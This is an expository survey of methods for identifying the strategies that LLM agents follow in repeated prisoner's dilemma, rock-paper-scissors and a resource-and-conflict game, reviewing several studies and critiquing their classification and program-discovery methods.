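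In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in the current round whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the game repeats, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds.

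Five strategies appear in most comparisons.

- Always cooperate and always defect ignore the other player.
- Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.
- Win-stay lose-shift is the keep-or-change rule again. It starts by cooperating and counts 5 or 3 points as a win and 1 or 0 as a loss. It therefore cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move, and defects after a round in which they made different ones.

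### Scoring similarity to a coded strategy

The simplest method is to count how many of the agent's moves a coded strategy would also have made. The table shows how each strategy replies to an opponent who plays C C D C C D C.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
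| Tit for tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C |

If an agent plays C C C D C C D, tit for tat matches all seven moves. Grim trigger and always cooperate each match five, win-stay lose-shift matches four, and always defect matches two.

These scores compare the agent's moves with the sequence each strategy would have produced by itself, which is how Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) describe their similarity measure in *Nicer Than Humans*. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) instead uses one-step agreement for a related game. The choice matters for win-stay lose-shift, because that strategy depends on its own last move. Under one-step agreement, it matches six of seven moves, missing only round 5, and ranks ahead of grim trigger. Replaying the opponent's moves against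 a coded strategy makes sense only if the opponent was not reacting to the agent, because a reactive opponent such as tit-for-tat would have answered each strategy differently.

The table also shows that some games can't distinguish between strategies. Through round 3, every strategy except always defect makes the same moves. The first defection separates always cooperate from the rest in round 4 and tit for tat in round 5, but grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift remain identical until round 7, after the second defection. If the opponent had always cooperated, all four strategies would have made the same moves throughout, so even a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would give no evidence about which of the four an agent follows.

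Any method that must return a single label has to break such ties. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* uses a fixed order of priority: when an agent's moves satisfy the conditions for several labels, it assigns the one with the highest priority.

### Strategy frequency estimation

Experimental economists use a more careful method, called strategy frequency estimation, to estimate how many people in an experiment follow each strategy. It allows for slips and analyses many players together.

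It starts from a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each player follows one of them, but in any round makes the opposite move with a small probability γ, the error rate. A record with h hits and m misses under strategy k then has the same kind of likelihood as in the six-round example:

P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^h × γ^m

With γ at 0.1 and each prediction based on the player's actual history, the record C C C D C C D has a likelihood of 0.478 under tit for tat, 0.053 under win-stay lose-shift, 0.006 under either grim trigger or always cooperate, and almost zero under always defect. If all five strategies were equally common, the player would have an 88 percent chance of following tit for tat and a 10 percent chance of following win-stay lose-shift with one error.

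The method does not assume that the strategies are equally common. It gives each one an unknown share π_k, with the shares adding up to 1, so the probability of one player's record is a mixture:

P(record) = Σ_k π_k × P(record | k)

A computer then searches for the shares and the error rate that make all the players' records together most probable.

As a result, players whose games were uninformative are counted according to what other players did. Suppose the list contains only always cooperate and tit for tat. Six players cooperate throughout with partners who never defect. Four others meet a defection and respond exactly as tit for tat would. The best estimate is that 100 percent of players follow tit for tat, because the six cooperative records are equally probable under either strategy and only the other four affect the shares.

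The researcher still has to decide which strategies to put on the list. Adding one can never worsen the best fit, so researchers penalize longer lists, often with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = p × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here p is the number of estimated parameters, n the number of observations and L the highest likelihood the model reaches. The list of strategies with the lowest value is preferred. Each added strategy means one more share to estimate, so with 1,620 observations it must make the data about 40 times more probable to lower the value. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used the criterion to settle on six strategies: the five above and a milder trigger strategy that punishes for two rounds. They avoided an earlier study's list of 24 strategies partly because their games were too short to distinguish that many.

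### Early results: grim trigger and always cooperate

The first studies of LLM agents in this game often found behavior similar to grim trigger. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 always kept defecting after the other player defected once.

Fontana and colleagues made a more systematic comparison with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against each of a set of random opponents, which cooperated with a fixed probability, from 0 to 1, whatever the model did. Random opponents produce a good mixture of histories for telling strategies apart, but they never reward cooperation, so always defecting earns the most.

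Frequency estimation matched Llama 3 to grim trigger against every opponent. It matched Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to grim trigger against hostile opponents and to the always-cooperate strategy when the opponent cooperated more than about 60 percent of the time. No other strategy on the list scored significantly.

The grim trigger label is plausible for Llama 3, which cooperated in less than 30 percent of rounds against every opponent that ever defected and in nearly all rounds against the one that never did. It is much less convincing for GPT-3.5. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, grim trigger cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the other 98. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds against opponents that cooperated half the time or less. Grim trigger may have been the closest strategy on the list, but it mispredicts a large share of those moves.

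The harness also affected the result. When Llama 2 could see the whole history of a game against an opponent that always defected, it began to defect after 5 to 10 rounds but returned to full cooperation after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues therefore showed only the last ten rounds in all the main experiments. In their example prompt, even the totals of past moves cover only those rounds. True grim trigger requires an agent to remember a single defection from 30 rounds ago, which an agent in this harness can't do. It might still continue a punishment because it sees its own recent defections.

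### The 2025 tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, put LLM agents into tournaments with coded strategies. Six of the seven tournaments included ten such strategies, and those that scored well had more copies in the next phase. After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent, given in the prompt.

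Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each agent cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than assigning it a label. The same four percentages can describe a coded strategy, so agents and strategies are easy to compare. The percentages for Claude 3 Haiku come from a tournament in which the only other players were two LLMs, a coded learning algorithm and a random player.

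| Cooperates after: | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tit for tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% ending | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% ending | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
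| GPT-4o mini, 10% ending | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% ending | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 10% ending | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

Gemini was close to grim trigger in both conditions. GPT-4o mini was also closest to grim trigger when matches were longer, but slightly closer to tit for tat when they were shorter. Its label changes only because of the third column, where tit for tat and grim trigger differ. Claude 3 Haiku was about equally far from always cooperate and tit for tat, and neither describes it well.

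The percentages are averages over many opponents, so a value near 50 percent is ambiguous. An agent that cooperates 56 percent of the time after exploiting its partner may be choosing almost at random, or it may cooperate with some kinds of opponent and not others.

In the tournament where matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected almost always and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and died out. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so GPT-4o mini rarely had a previous move to respond to. In the six cases where a partner had exploited it and the match continued, it defected five times. Six moves are too few to decide which strategy it followed, but they look more like tit for tat or grim trigger than the pure, unconditional cooperation that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe.

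They also ran each condition only once, so chance may have affected which players multiplied. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a similar tournament that repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds.

### People and GPT-5.2 in the same games

Anwar and Georgalos studied 234 people who played either GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. The main estimates classify the people, so they don't show how an LLM agent plays. For example, the always-defect strategy had a share of 40 percent among people who faced an AI and could not chat.

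A separate set of estimates classifies GPT-5.2. Tit for tat had the largest share in all three conditions.

| GPT-5.2's estimated strategy | No chat | Chat before the first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Rounds that follow a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% |

GPT-5.2's estimated error rate was 2 to 3 percent, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the people, so the listed strategies fit the model much better. Among people, a 43 percent share for grim trigger means that some follow it and others do not. But the AI partners were all the same model, so their shares reflect differences between runs or an inability to tell the strategies apart.

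Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes across conditions to the histories GPT-5.2 faced. With chat, people rarely defected, so few rounds could distinguish the cooperative strategies, which differ only after a defection. Tit for tat and grim trigger are even harder to tell apart, because they differ only when the person defects and then cooperates again. GPT-5.2 often kept punishing until the end of a game, which fits grim trigger, but also fits tit for tat if the person kept defecting. The estimate without chat is the most reliable of the three, because people defected often enough to test the model's response.

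### Choosing opponents that separate strategies

The seven-round example didn't separate all five strategies until the last move, but a better choice of opponent moves can separate them in four rounds. If the opponent opens with D C D, the strategies play as follows.

| Strategy | First four moves |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C |
| Always defect | D D D D |
| Tit for tat | C D C D |
| Grim trigger | C D D D |
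| Win-stay lose-shift | C D D C |

No shorter sequence works. The opponent has to defect so that the agent can respond, cooperate to see whether the agent forgives, and defect again to see whether mutual defection makes the agent switch back. (The sequence D D C also works.)

Cooperative opponents are poor tests for the same reason. At least five of the ten coded strategies in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments never defect first, so an agent that also never defects first will cooperate with them until the match ends. The tournaments also included an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and playing against it separates all five strategies by round 5. A match reaches that round 66 percent of the time if the chance of ending after each round is 10 percent, 32 percent if it is 25 percent, and 0.4 percent if it is 75 percent.

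Using the same fixed opponents for every model also means that differences between models cannot come from opponents that adapted to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses fixed opponents for this reason.

Instead of having the agent play an opponent, a researcher can also write the history directly. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, gave small open models all 64 possible histories of three rounds and recorded their fourth move. Tit for tat and grim trigger disagree after 24 of those histories, and win-stay lose-shift disagrees with each of them after 32. However, many of the histories contain moves the agent would never have made, and it may respond to such a history differently than to one from its own play.

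One game is not enough to identify an agent's strategy, whatever the opponent. In a preliminary experiment with Mixtral 8x7B at a temperature of only 0.1, Chojnacki found that the agent defected in over 60 percent of rounds in some games and almost never in others, even though the prompt was the same and the opponent always cooperated. A strategy label based on one kind of game would therefore be wrong for the other.

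The prompt should probably not name the game either, because training data contains many descriptions of the famous strategies. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a model's written reasoning and withholds both the game's name and the opponent's strategy.

### When no strategy on the list fits

These methods can only choose from the strategies they are given. Suppose a list omits grim trigger, and an agent that follows grim trigger perfectly meets the opponent from the first example. Given the agent's actual history, win-stay lose-shift mispredicts only the agent's last move, tit for tat mispredicts two moves, and the others mispredict three or four. A method using this list will report that the agent played win-stay lose-shift and made one error.

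In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to handle this problem with confidence scores. They trained a classifier on simulated players following four strategies (the usual five without grim trigger), applied it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and set aside the cases where its confidence was low. But such a classifier only compares the four strategies with each other, so it can assign high confidence to one of them even when the agent follows none.

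Some of the same researchers used a better check the next year. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 games of ten rounds, each against a copy of itself. Before using a classifier, they recorded whether each agent's moves exactly matched one of the four strategies, several of them or none. When none matched, the classifier still assigned a label, but readers can see how often this happened. The classifier supplied 95 percent of the tit-for-tat labels and 97 percent of the win-stay lose-shift labels.

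They also counted the moves that departed from the nearest strategy. At the smallest and largest payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged about two such moves in ten. That is only about one move better than chance, since two players flipping coins would each be about three moves away from the nearest of the four strategies. Qwen3 235B, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fit more closely, averaging between 0.3 and 1.4.

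It is less clear what the agents were doing instead. In all five models, the agent's own previous move predicted its next one better than the partner's previous move did. This could be the habit that complicated the bandit results, which none of the four strategies includes. But Han and colleagues pooled many games to calculate these rates. If a model always cooperates in some games and always defects in others, its last move will predict its next one very well in the pooled data, even if it has no habit within a game. Qwen and Grok often played this way. Claude rarely did, so its results are better evidence of habit, but the difference between the two predictors was modest in its case.

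The list also leaves out influences other than past moves. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which doesn't change the moves any of the four strategies would make. But Grok's cooperation rate was 27 percent at the smallest payoffs and 91 percent at twice the original ones. Huynh and colleagues saw agents defect more often as the end of a game approached, whereas none of the strategies depends on the round number. A researcher could add strategies that respond to payoff size or the round number, but would have to think of them first. Alternatively, an automated search could propose the candidates, which researchers have tried with repeated rock-paper-scissors.

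## Repeated rock-paper-scissors: programs found by automated search

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used an automated search to find short computer programs that predict how people and four LLMs play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They then read the programs to see how the players differ. (The lead author is not the Wang of the planet experiment.)

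The method comes from *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), which used an LLM to write and revise programs that predict the choices of three species in a reward-learning task. The programs predicted each species' choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

### The game and the fifteen bots

Each game lasts 300 rounds. A win adds 3 points to a player's score, a tie adds nothing and a loss subtracts 1. If both players choose at random, with each move equally likely, neither can gain by being the only one to change strategy, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses this way, but that player wins only a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. To win more often, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

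The opponents were 15 bots, all of which had such a pattern.

| Bots | How they choose their next move |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Go through the three moves in a fixed order, one forwards and one backwards |
| 3 | Play the move that beats the player's last move |
| 4 | Copy the player's last move |
| 5 and 6 | Repeat their own last move, or go one step forwards or backwards from it, depending on whether they won, lost or tied |
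| 7 | Like 5 and 6, but the step also depends on their previous step |
| 8 to 15 | Count patterns in the player's past moves, predict the next one and play the move that beats it |

Bots 1 to 7 follow their rule 90 percent of the time, while bots 8 to 15 always act on their prediction. Bot 10, for example, counts how often the player makes each move after rock, after paper and after scissors.

The human data come from an experiment that Brockbank and Vul published in 2024, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. These were among the strongest models available in late 2025. The models used their default reasoning settings and a temperature of 0.5.

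The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. These models found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. No player did much better than chance against bot 7. People and GPT OSS 120B were also close to chance against bots 5 and 6, where the other three LLMs outperformed them the most. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on. People and GPT OSS 120B won fewer than a third of the rounds against the two hardest adaptive bots, while the other three LLMs won slightly more than a third.

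### How the search works

The search ran on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind tool that improves programs through repeated rounds of editing and selection.

1. The search starts from a template program. After each round, the program receives the player's move, the opponent's move, the points and a set of stored numbers that serve as its memory. It returns a score for each possible next move and an updated memory, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. The first version gives every move the same score, so it is the Nash equilibrium.
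2. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives an existing program to improve, along with several other programs and their scores, and proposes edits.
3. A program may have up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. Gradient descent fits them to the data by repeatedly changing them slightly in the direction that makes the player's choices more probable.
4. The program gets two scores. One is its likelihood per choice, with the numbers fitted on half of the games and tested on the other half, and then the reverse. The other is its Halstead effort, a measure of complexity.
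5. Programs that do well on these scores become the starting points for further edits.

Wang and colleagues ran the search three times for each player, using half of the games and keeping the rest for the final evaluation.

The template also prevents a program from using the choice it is supposed to predict, because the program receives only rounds that are already over and separate code calculates the likelihood. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran a similar search on people's choices in a planning task. When they switched off their validity checks, up to 2.5 percent of the accepted programs used the choice they were supposed to predict, and up to 18 percent gave different outputs for the same input. Some of the searches without these checks had much better scores than the valid ones.

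### Halstead effort

Halstead effort estimates how hard a program is to understand by counting its symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as = or +, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. If a program has η₁ different operators and η₂ different operands, which occur N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

difficulty = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

effort = volume × difficulty

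For example, the Rescorla-Wagner rule from the bandit tasks, V = V + A × (r − V), has four operators, each used once, if brackets are not counted. It has three different operands (V, A and r), used five times in total. Its volume is 9 × log₂ 7 = 25.3, its difficulty is 2 × 5/3 = 3.3, and its effort is 84. A second line that makes the value of another option fade, U = D × U, raises the effort to 142.

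The measure does not account for what the symbols mean, so a program with misleading names scores the same as one with clear names. The score also barely depends on how much a program remembers, because a table with 27 entries takes only a few more symbols to write than a table with three. The search therefore did little to favor small tables, which matters because the main finding concerns their size.

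### The simplest program within 0.005 of the best

The search produces many programs that predict almost equally well but differ greatly in complexity. Wang and colleagues first keep only the programs on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other program beats on prediction or simplicity without being worse on the other. From these they pick the simplest program whose likelihood per choice is within 0.005 of the best program's.

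The result depends on that tolerance. Suppose the best program has a likelihood of 0.500 and three successively simpler ones have 0.497, 0.493 and 0.482. A tolerance of 0.005 selects the program with 0.497, a tolerance of 0.01 selects the one with 0.493, and a tolerance of 0.02 selects the simplest. If only the programs with 0.500 and 0.497 keep a record of the opponent's moves, a researcher who chose 0.01 would conclude that the player ignores the opponent.

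A difference of 0.005 in likelihood can also reflect real regularities, so the rule may leave some out to get a readable program. The selected program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, has a likelihood of 0.491. A program with 0.496 would make a complete game of 300 choices about 20 times as probable, and the advantage multiplies with every further game.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict choices in five bandit-like tasks, and then for simpler versions that kept at least 50, 75 or 90 percent of the best program's advantage over a hand-built model. On average, these versions had about 10, 14 and 30 percent of the best program's Halstead effort. The researchers found the simplest versions easy to understand, but often could not fully understand the 90 percent versions.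 In three of the five tasks, the best program's whole advantage over the hand-built model was only about 0.005, which is as much as the rock-paper-scissors rule allows a program to lose.

### How well the programs predict

Wang and colleagues compared the best programs with three other models. The Nash equilibrium gives every choice a probability of one third. The second model comes from experience-weighted attraction, a theory of how people learn in games. Each move j has an attraction A_j, and after every round the model updates it:

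A_j ← (φ × N × A_j + w_j × payoff_j) / (ρ × N + 1)

Here payoff_j is what move j earned or would have earned, and N is a running measure of past experience. φ and ρ control how fast old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. The weight w_j is 1 for the move the player made and δ for the other two. The player learns only from the move it made if δ is 0, and equally from all three moves if δ is 1, like the fictitious player in the bandit tasks. For example, if a player loses with rock against paper, scissors would have earned 3 points, so with δ at 0.5 the model credits scissors with 1.5 points.

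Wang and colleagues extended this model to also forecast the opponent's move and keep separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. If these histories were equally common, each would occur fewer than four times in a game. The extended model may therefore be a weak competitor, because it has few chances to learn what to do after each history.

The third model is a recurrent neural network. It carries a memory from round to round and can learn many kinds of patterns, but it is hard to interpret.

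All the models predicted much better than the Nash equilibrium, and the discovered programs beat the attraction model for all five players. The programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the network did, and predicted the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 better. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of its training games. Its score is therefore not a noise ceiling.

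The reported scores are probably slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues used the held-out games to choose the best of the three runs for every method, and again to choose the simplest good program.

### Using one player's program to predict another

Next, Wang and colleagues took the simple program selected for each player, refitted its parameters to every other player's choices and measured how well it predicted those choices. If a program still predicts badly after refitting, its structure is wrong for that player. Scores are comparable only between programs tested on the same player, because some players are more predictable than others.

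The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices well. The reported gaps from the best program were 0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 for GPT 5.1's. The program for humans predicted every LLM's choices worse than that LLM's own program did, and the LLMs' programs predicted people's choices worse than the program for humans did. The program for GPT OSS 120B predicted the other players poorly.

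These results are good evidence that the LLMs play differently from people. They are weaker evidence of how the three strongest LLMs differ from one another, because somewhat different programs predict the same choices almost equally well.

### What the programs contain

All five programs learn values much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, and let old values fade. Each also keeps an opponent model, a record of which moves the opponent tends to make. They differ mainly in the sizes of their tables.

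| Player | Entries in the value table | Entries in the opponent model | What the opponent model records |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 27 | 9 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |

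A value table with 27 entries holds a value for each of the three possible next moves after each of the nine combinations of the two players' last moves. GPT OSS 120B's program has only one value per move, whatever happened in the last round.

According to the paper's summary of the programs, every player except GPT 5.1 also tends to repeat its last move. But the published code for Gemini 2.5 Flash contains only a term that favors switching. This discrepancy is a reason to interpret such programs from their code rather than from the summary.

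### Do larger opponent models explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues conclude that Gemini and GPT 5.1 won more often than people because they keep more complex models of their opponents. The lay summary of *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* calls this explanation only likely.

The explanation is plausible, since a player can beat bots 1 and 2 by noticing what usually follows rock, but not by knowing only how often the opponent plays rock. But the programs are weaker evidence for it than they appear. A player who nearly always beats a bot must be choosing the right reply to the bot's next move, so a program that predicts the bot will also predict the player, however the player arrived at the reply. The program may therefore contain a good opponent model partly because the player wins.

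The size of the opponent model also doesn't match the order of the win rates. The opponent models in the programs for people and GPT OSS 120B both have three entries, yet GPT OSS 120B won less often. Its program's smaller value table could explain this, but then the opponent model alone doesn't explain the win rates.

Bots 5 and 6 are harder for the explanation to account for, because the three strongest LLMs outperformed people most against these bots. Each bot's next move depends on its own last move and on whether it won, lost or tied. The opponent models in the table record the bot's moves but not the results. If the bot wins, loses and ties equally often after a given move, it also repeats, steps forwards and steps backwards equally often, so counting what follows that move doesn't help predict its next one. The count becomes useful only once the player is winning most rounds, because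 the bot then mostly follows its rule for losses.

The value table has the information that the opponent model lacks. The two players' last moves determine who won, and therefore what bot 5 or 6 will probably do next. A player could learn the best reply to each of the nine combinations of these moves without a separate opponent model.

Faster learning may also explain the higher win rates. The programs for Gemini and GPT 5.1 also update the values of moves the player did not make, as experience-weighted attraction does when δ is above 0, so the player can learn about all three replies to a situation from one round. The human program updates only the value of the move the player made, so it learns more slowly. GPT OSS 120B's program has a cruder version of the update, but with only three values it cannot learn a different reply for each situation. Faster learning with a large value table fits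 the order of the win rates at least as well as a larger opponent model does.

The human program is also harder to interpret than its three-entry opponent model suggests. According to the summary, it predicts the opponent's next move and favors the best reply. The published code instead seems to use a running average of the opponent's moves to look up entries in the value table. If that average changes slowly, it blurs the opponent's last move, which a player needs to know against bots 5 and 6. This would support a version of Wang and colleagues' explanation. If the average changes quickly, it nearly equals the last move, and the human value table works much like Gemini's. A fitted number determines how quickly the average changes, so the size of the table is not enough to tell which case applies.

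Two features of the experiment may also have contributed to the difference. First, in every round the LLMs received a the full written list of earlier rounds and were told to consider the opponent's strategy, while people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. A person with the same written record might notice more patterns. Second, most people played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameter values to all of them. Their program therefore describes an average person, and they point out that expert players would probably model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

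The result may not extend to other opponents or models either. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six older LLMs, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, against two bots that react to the last result, as bots 5 and 6 do. The first bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. Against it, the LLMs averaged 4.5 more wins than the bot, and people averaged 2.0 more. The second bot repeated its move after a loss and changed it after a win. Against it, the LLMs averaged 6.4 fewer wins than the bot, and people averaged 6.4 more. So an LLM can exploit one simple rule better than people do and still lose to a very similar one.

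### Other programs might fit as well

Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses that have passed a test of prediction. They don't claim that the programs show how the players really decide, and other hypotheses may pass the same test.

Kwon and colleagues found an example in data from a task in which people choose among three options and the best option changes every 15 rounds. The standard model gives each person two learning rates, one for results that are better than expected and one for results that are worse. The search found a program with a single learning rate that gradually forgets the values of options the person has not chosen. This program predicted the choices slightly better than the standard model. In it, people differ in how they forget rather than in how they respond to good and bad results.

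*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to search for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule that transforms colored grids. When the search succeeded, it found a median of two different programs that gave exactly the same wrong answer. A 300-round game rules out many more programs than a single answer does, but the rock-paper-scissors programs also have up to ten numbers that can be adjusted to fit the game.

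The program a search finds depends partly on the program it starts from. In Kwon and colleagues' planning task, searches that started from an established learning model found clearly better programs than searches that started from an almost empty program. In the task with three options, searches that started from the almost empty program did better on average. Wang and colleagues started only from a template that plays at random.

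It probably also depends on the LLM that writes the programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of them, including those that describe Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The published prompt instructs it to act as an expert in behavioral game theory and develop "candidate models of human behavior", so it is likely to suggest mechanisms from research on people, such as learned values and a tendency to repeat moves. If an LLM agent does something that this research doesn't describe, the search may miss it or approximate it with mechanisms that the research does describe.

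Even when a program predicts well, its familiar-looking parts may not work the way they appear to. In programs for a human bandit task studied by Kasenberg and colleagues, the value of the chosen option appeared to be adjusted gradually. The researchers automatically simplified parts of the programs and found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked just as well. This led to a surprising prediction that a high reward makes people more likely to repeat a choice in the next round, but high rewards from earlier rounds make them more likely to switch. They then found this pattern in the data.

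### Three robustness checks

Wang and colleagues report three checks on their programs. In the first, they multiplied all the payoffs by ten and had Gemini 2.5 Flash play again. The likelihood of Gemini's program fell from 0.491 to 0.462, which they describe as a relatively minor decline. The new likelihood is still far above the 0.333 of random guessing, but the drop is almost six times the tolerance they used to choose between programs. The new games may simply have been harder to predict. Running the search again on these games would show whether a different program now fits better.

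The second check tests whether the ideas in the selected programs are unusual. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized every program on the Pareto frontiers for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of them learned values, and most of those that predicted well had an opponent model, so these two ideas do not depend on the exact tolerance. However, many of the programs are edited versions of one another, and the same LLM wrote and summarized them, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The check also does not test the size of the opponent model, which the main claim depends on.

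For the third check, Wang and colleagues replayed the recorded games, had each program choose a move in every round, and compared its win rate with the real player's. The two rates were close, particularly for bots 1 to 7. But the program chose each move from the real player's history rather than its own, so this was a one-step test, not a rollout comparison. A program that wins when it continues from a skilled player's history might not find the bot's pattern by itself.

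A rollout comparison would be easy, because the bots are programs too. Each discovered program could play complete games against all 15 bots, first as it is, then without its opponent model, and then without the updates for moves it did not make. If Gemini's program did just as well against bots 5 and 6 without its opponent model, the larger opponent model could not be why the program beats them.

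## A resource and conflict game: rule-based populations matched to group outcomes

The rock-paper-scissors programs predict one player's next move. When many LLM agents share a world, researchers can also test whether a population of simple agents would produce the same totals, such as the number of attacks. Bhandary and colleagues ran this test on a game of resources and war, with rule-based agents as the baseline. The rule-based agents play their own games, so the test compares rollouts rather than one-step agreement.

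### The game

The game comes from *Balancing long-term and short-term strategies in a sustainability game* (Bertolotti and Roman, 2024). Each player owns black blocks (polluting industry), green blocks (clean industry) and red blocks (military force). All players share a stock of brown blocks (the biosphere). Each turn, a player uses its black and green blocks to make new blocks, and may attack one neighbour. Every black block uses up one brown block per turn, as does every red block a player owns beyond its number of green blocks.

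An attacker wins if it has more red blocks than its target. Suppose a player with 12 red blocks attacks one with 5 red, 4 black and 10 green. Each loses 5 red blocks, and the attacker's remaining 7 capture the 4 black blocks and then 3 green ones. A player with no black or green blocks left is eliminated. If the brown blocks run out, everyone loses. Otherwise, all players who last until the final turn win together, unless one player has eliminated the rest.

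In the original game, green blocks can also make new brown blocks. Bhandary and colleagues disabled this action but let the LLM agents believe that it restores the biosphere.

The runs had 20 agents, each with about five neighbours, and lasted up to 40 turns. Each agent started with 5 black, 5 red and 10 green blocks, so the population began by using 100 brown blocks per turn. At that rate, a stock of 4,000 brown blocks would run out on turn 40 and a stock of 2,000 on turn 20. The rules and the starting stock therefore determine much of the outcome before any agent makes a decision.

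### Ten preferences and a language model

A rule-based agent has seven production preferences. Three concern its black blocks: making more black, converting black to green, and making red. Four concern its green blocks: making more green, converting green to black, making red, and making brown. The agent multiplies each preference by the number of blocks it has of the colour concerned, and scales the requests down if their total exceeds that number. For example, an agent with 10 black blocks and preferences of 1.0 for black, 0.4 for green and 0.6 for red requests 10, 4 and 6 blocks. The total is 20, twice what it has, so it gets 5, 2 and 3.

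Three more preferences govern attacks. Opportunism sets how attractive a target the agent looks for, with attractiveness based on the neighbour's black and green blocks minus its red ones. Risk sets how many red blocks the agent will commit. Aggressiveness is the probability that it attacks once it has picked a target. All 20 agents in a run had the same ten preferences, which the researchers drew at random and kept fixed throughout.

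The LLM agents ran on GPT-5 mini. Each prompt gave the agent its own blocks and the names of its neighbours. Depending on the condition, it could also include the neighbours' blocks, announcements of whom each neighbour planned to attack next, a statement that lying was allowed, and a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. In a final experiment, some agents also learned how many brown blocks remained.

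### What the prompts changed

A baseline that explains the LLM agents should reproduce these effects, or at least some of them.

| Added to the prompt | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' blocks | Brown blocks left at the end | 3.5% | 22.6% |
| Announcements | Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
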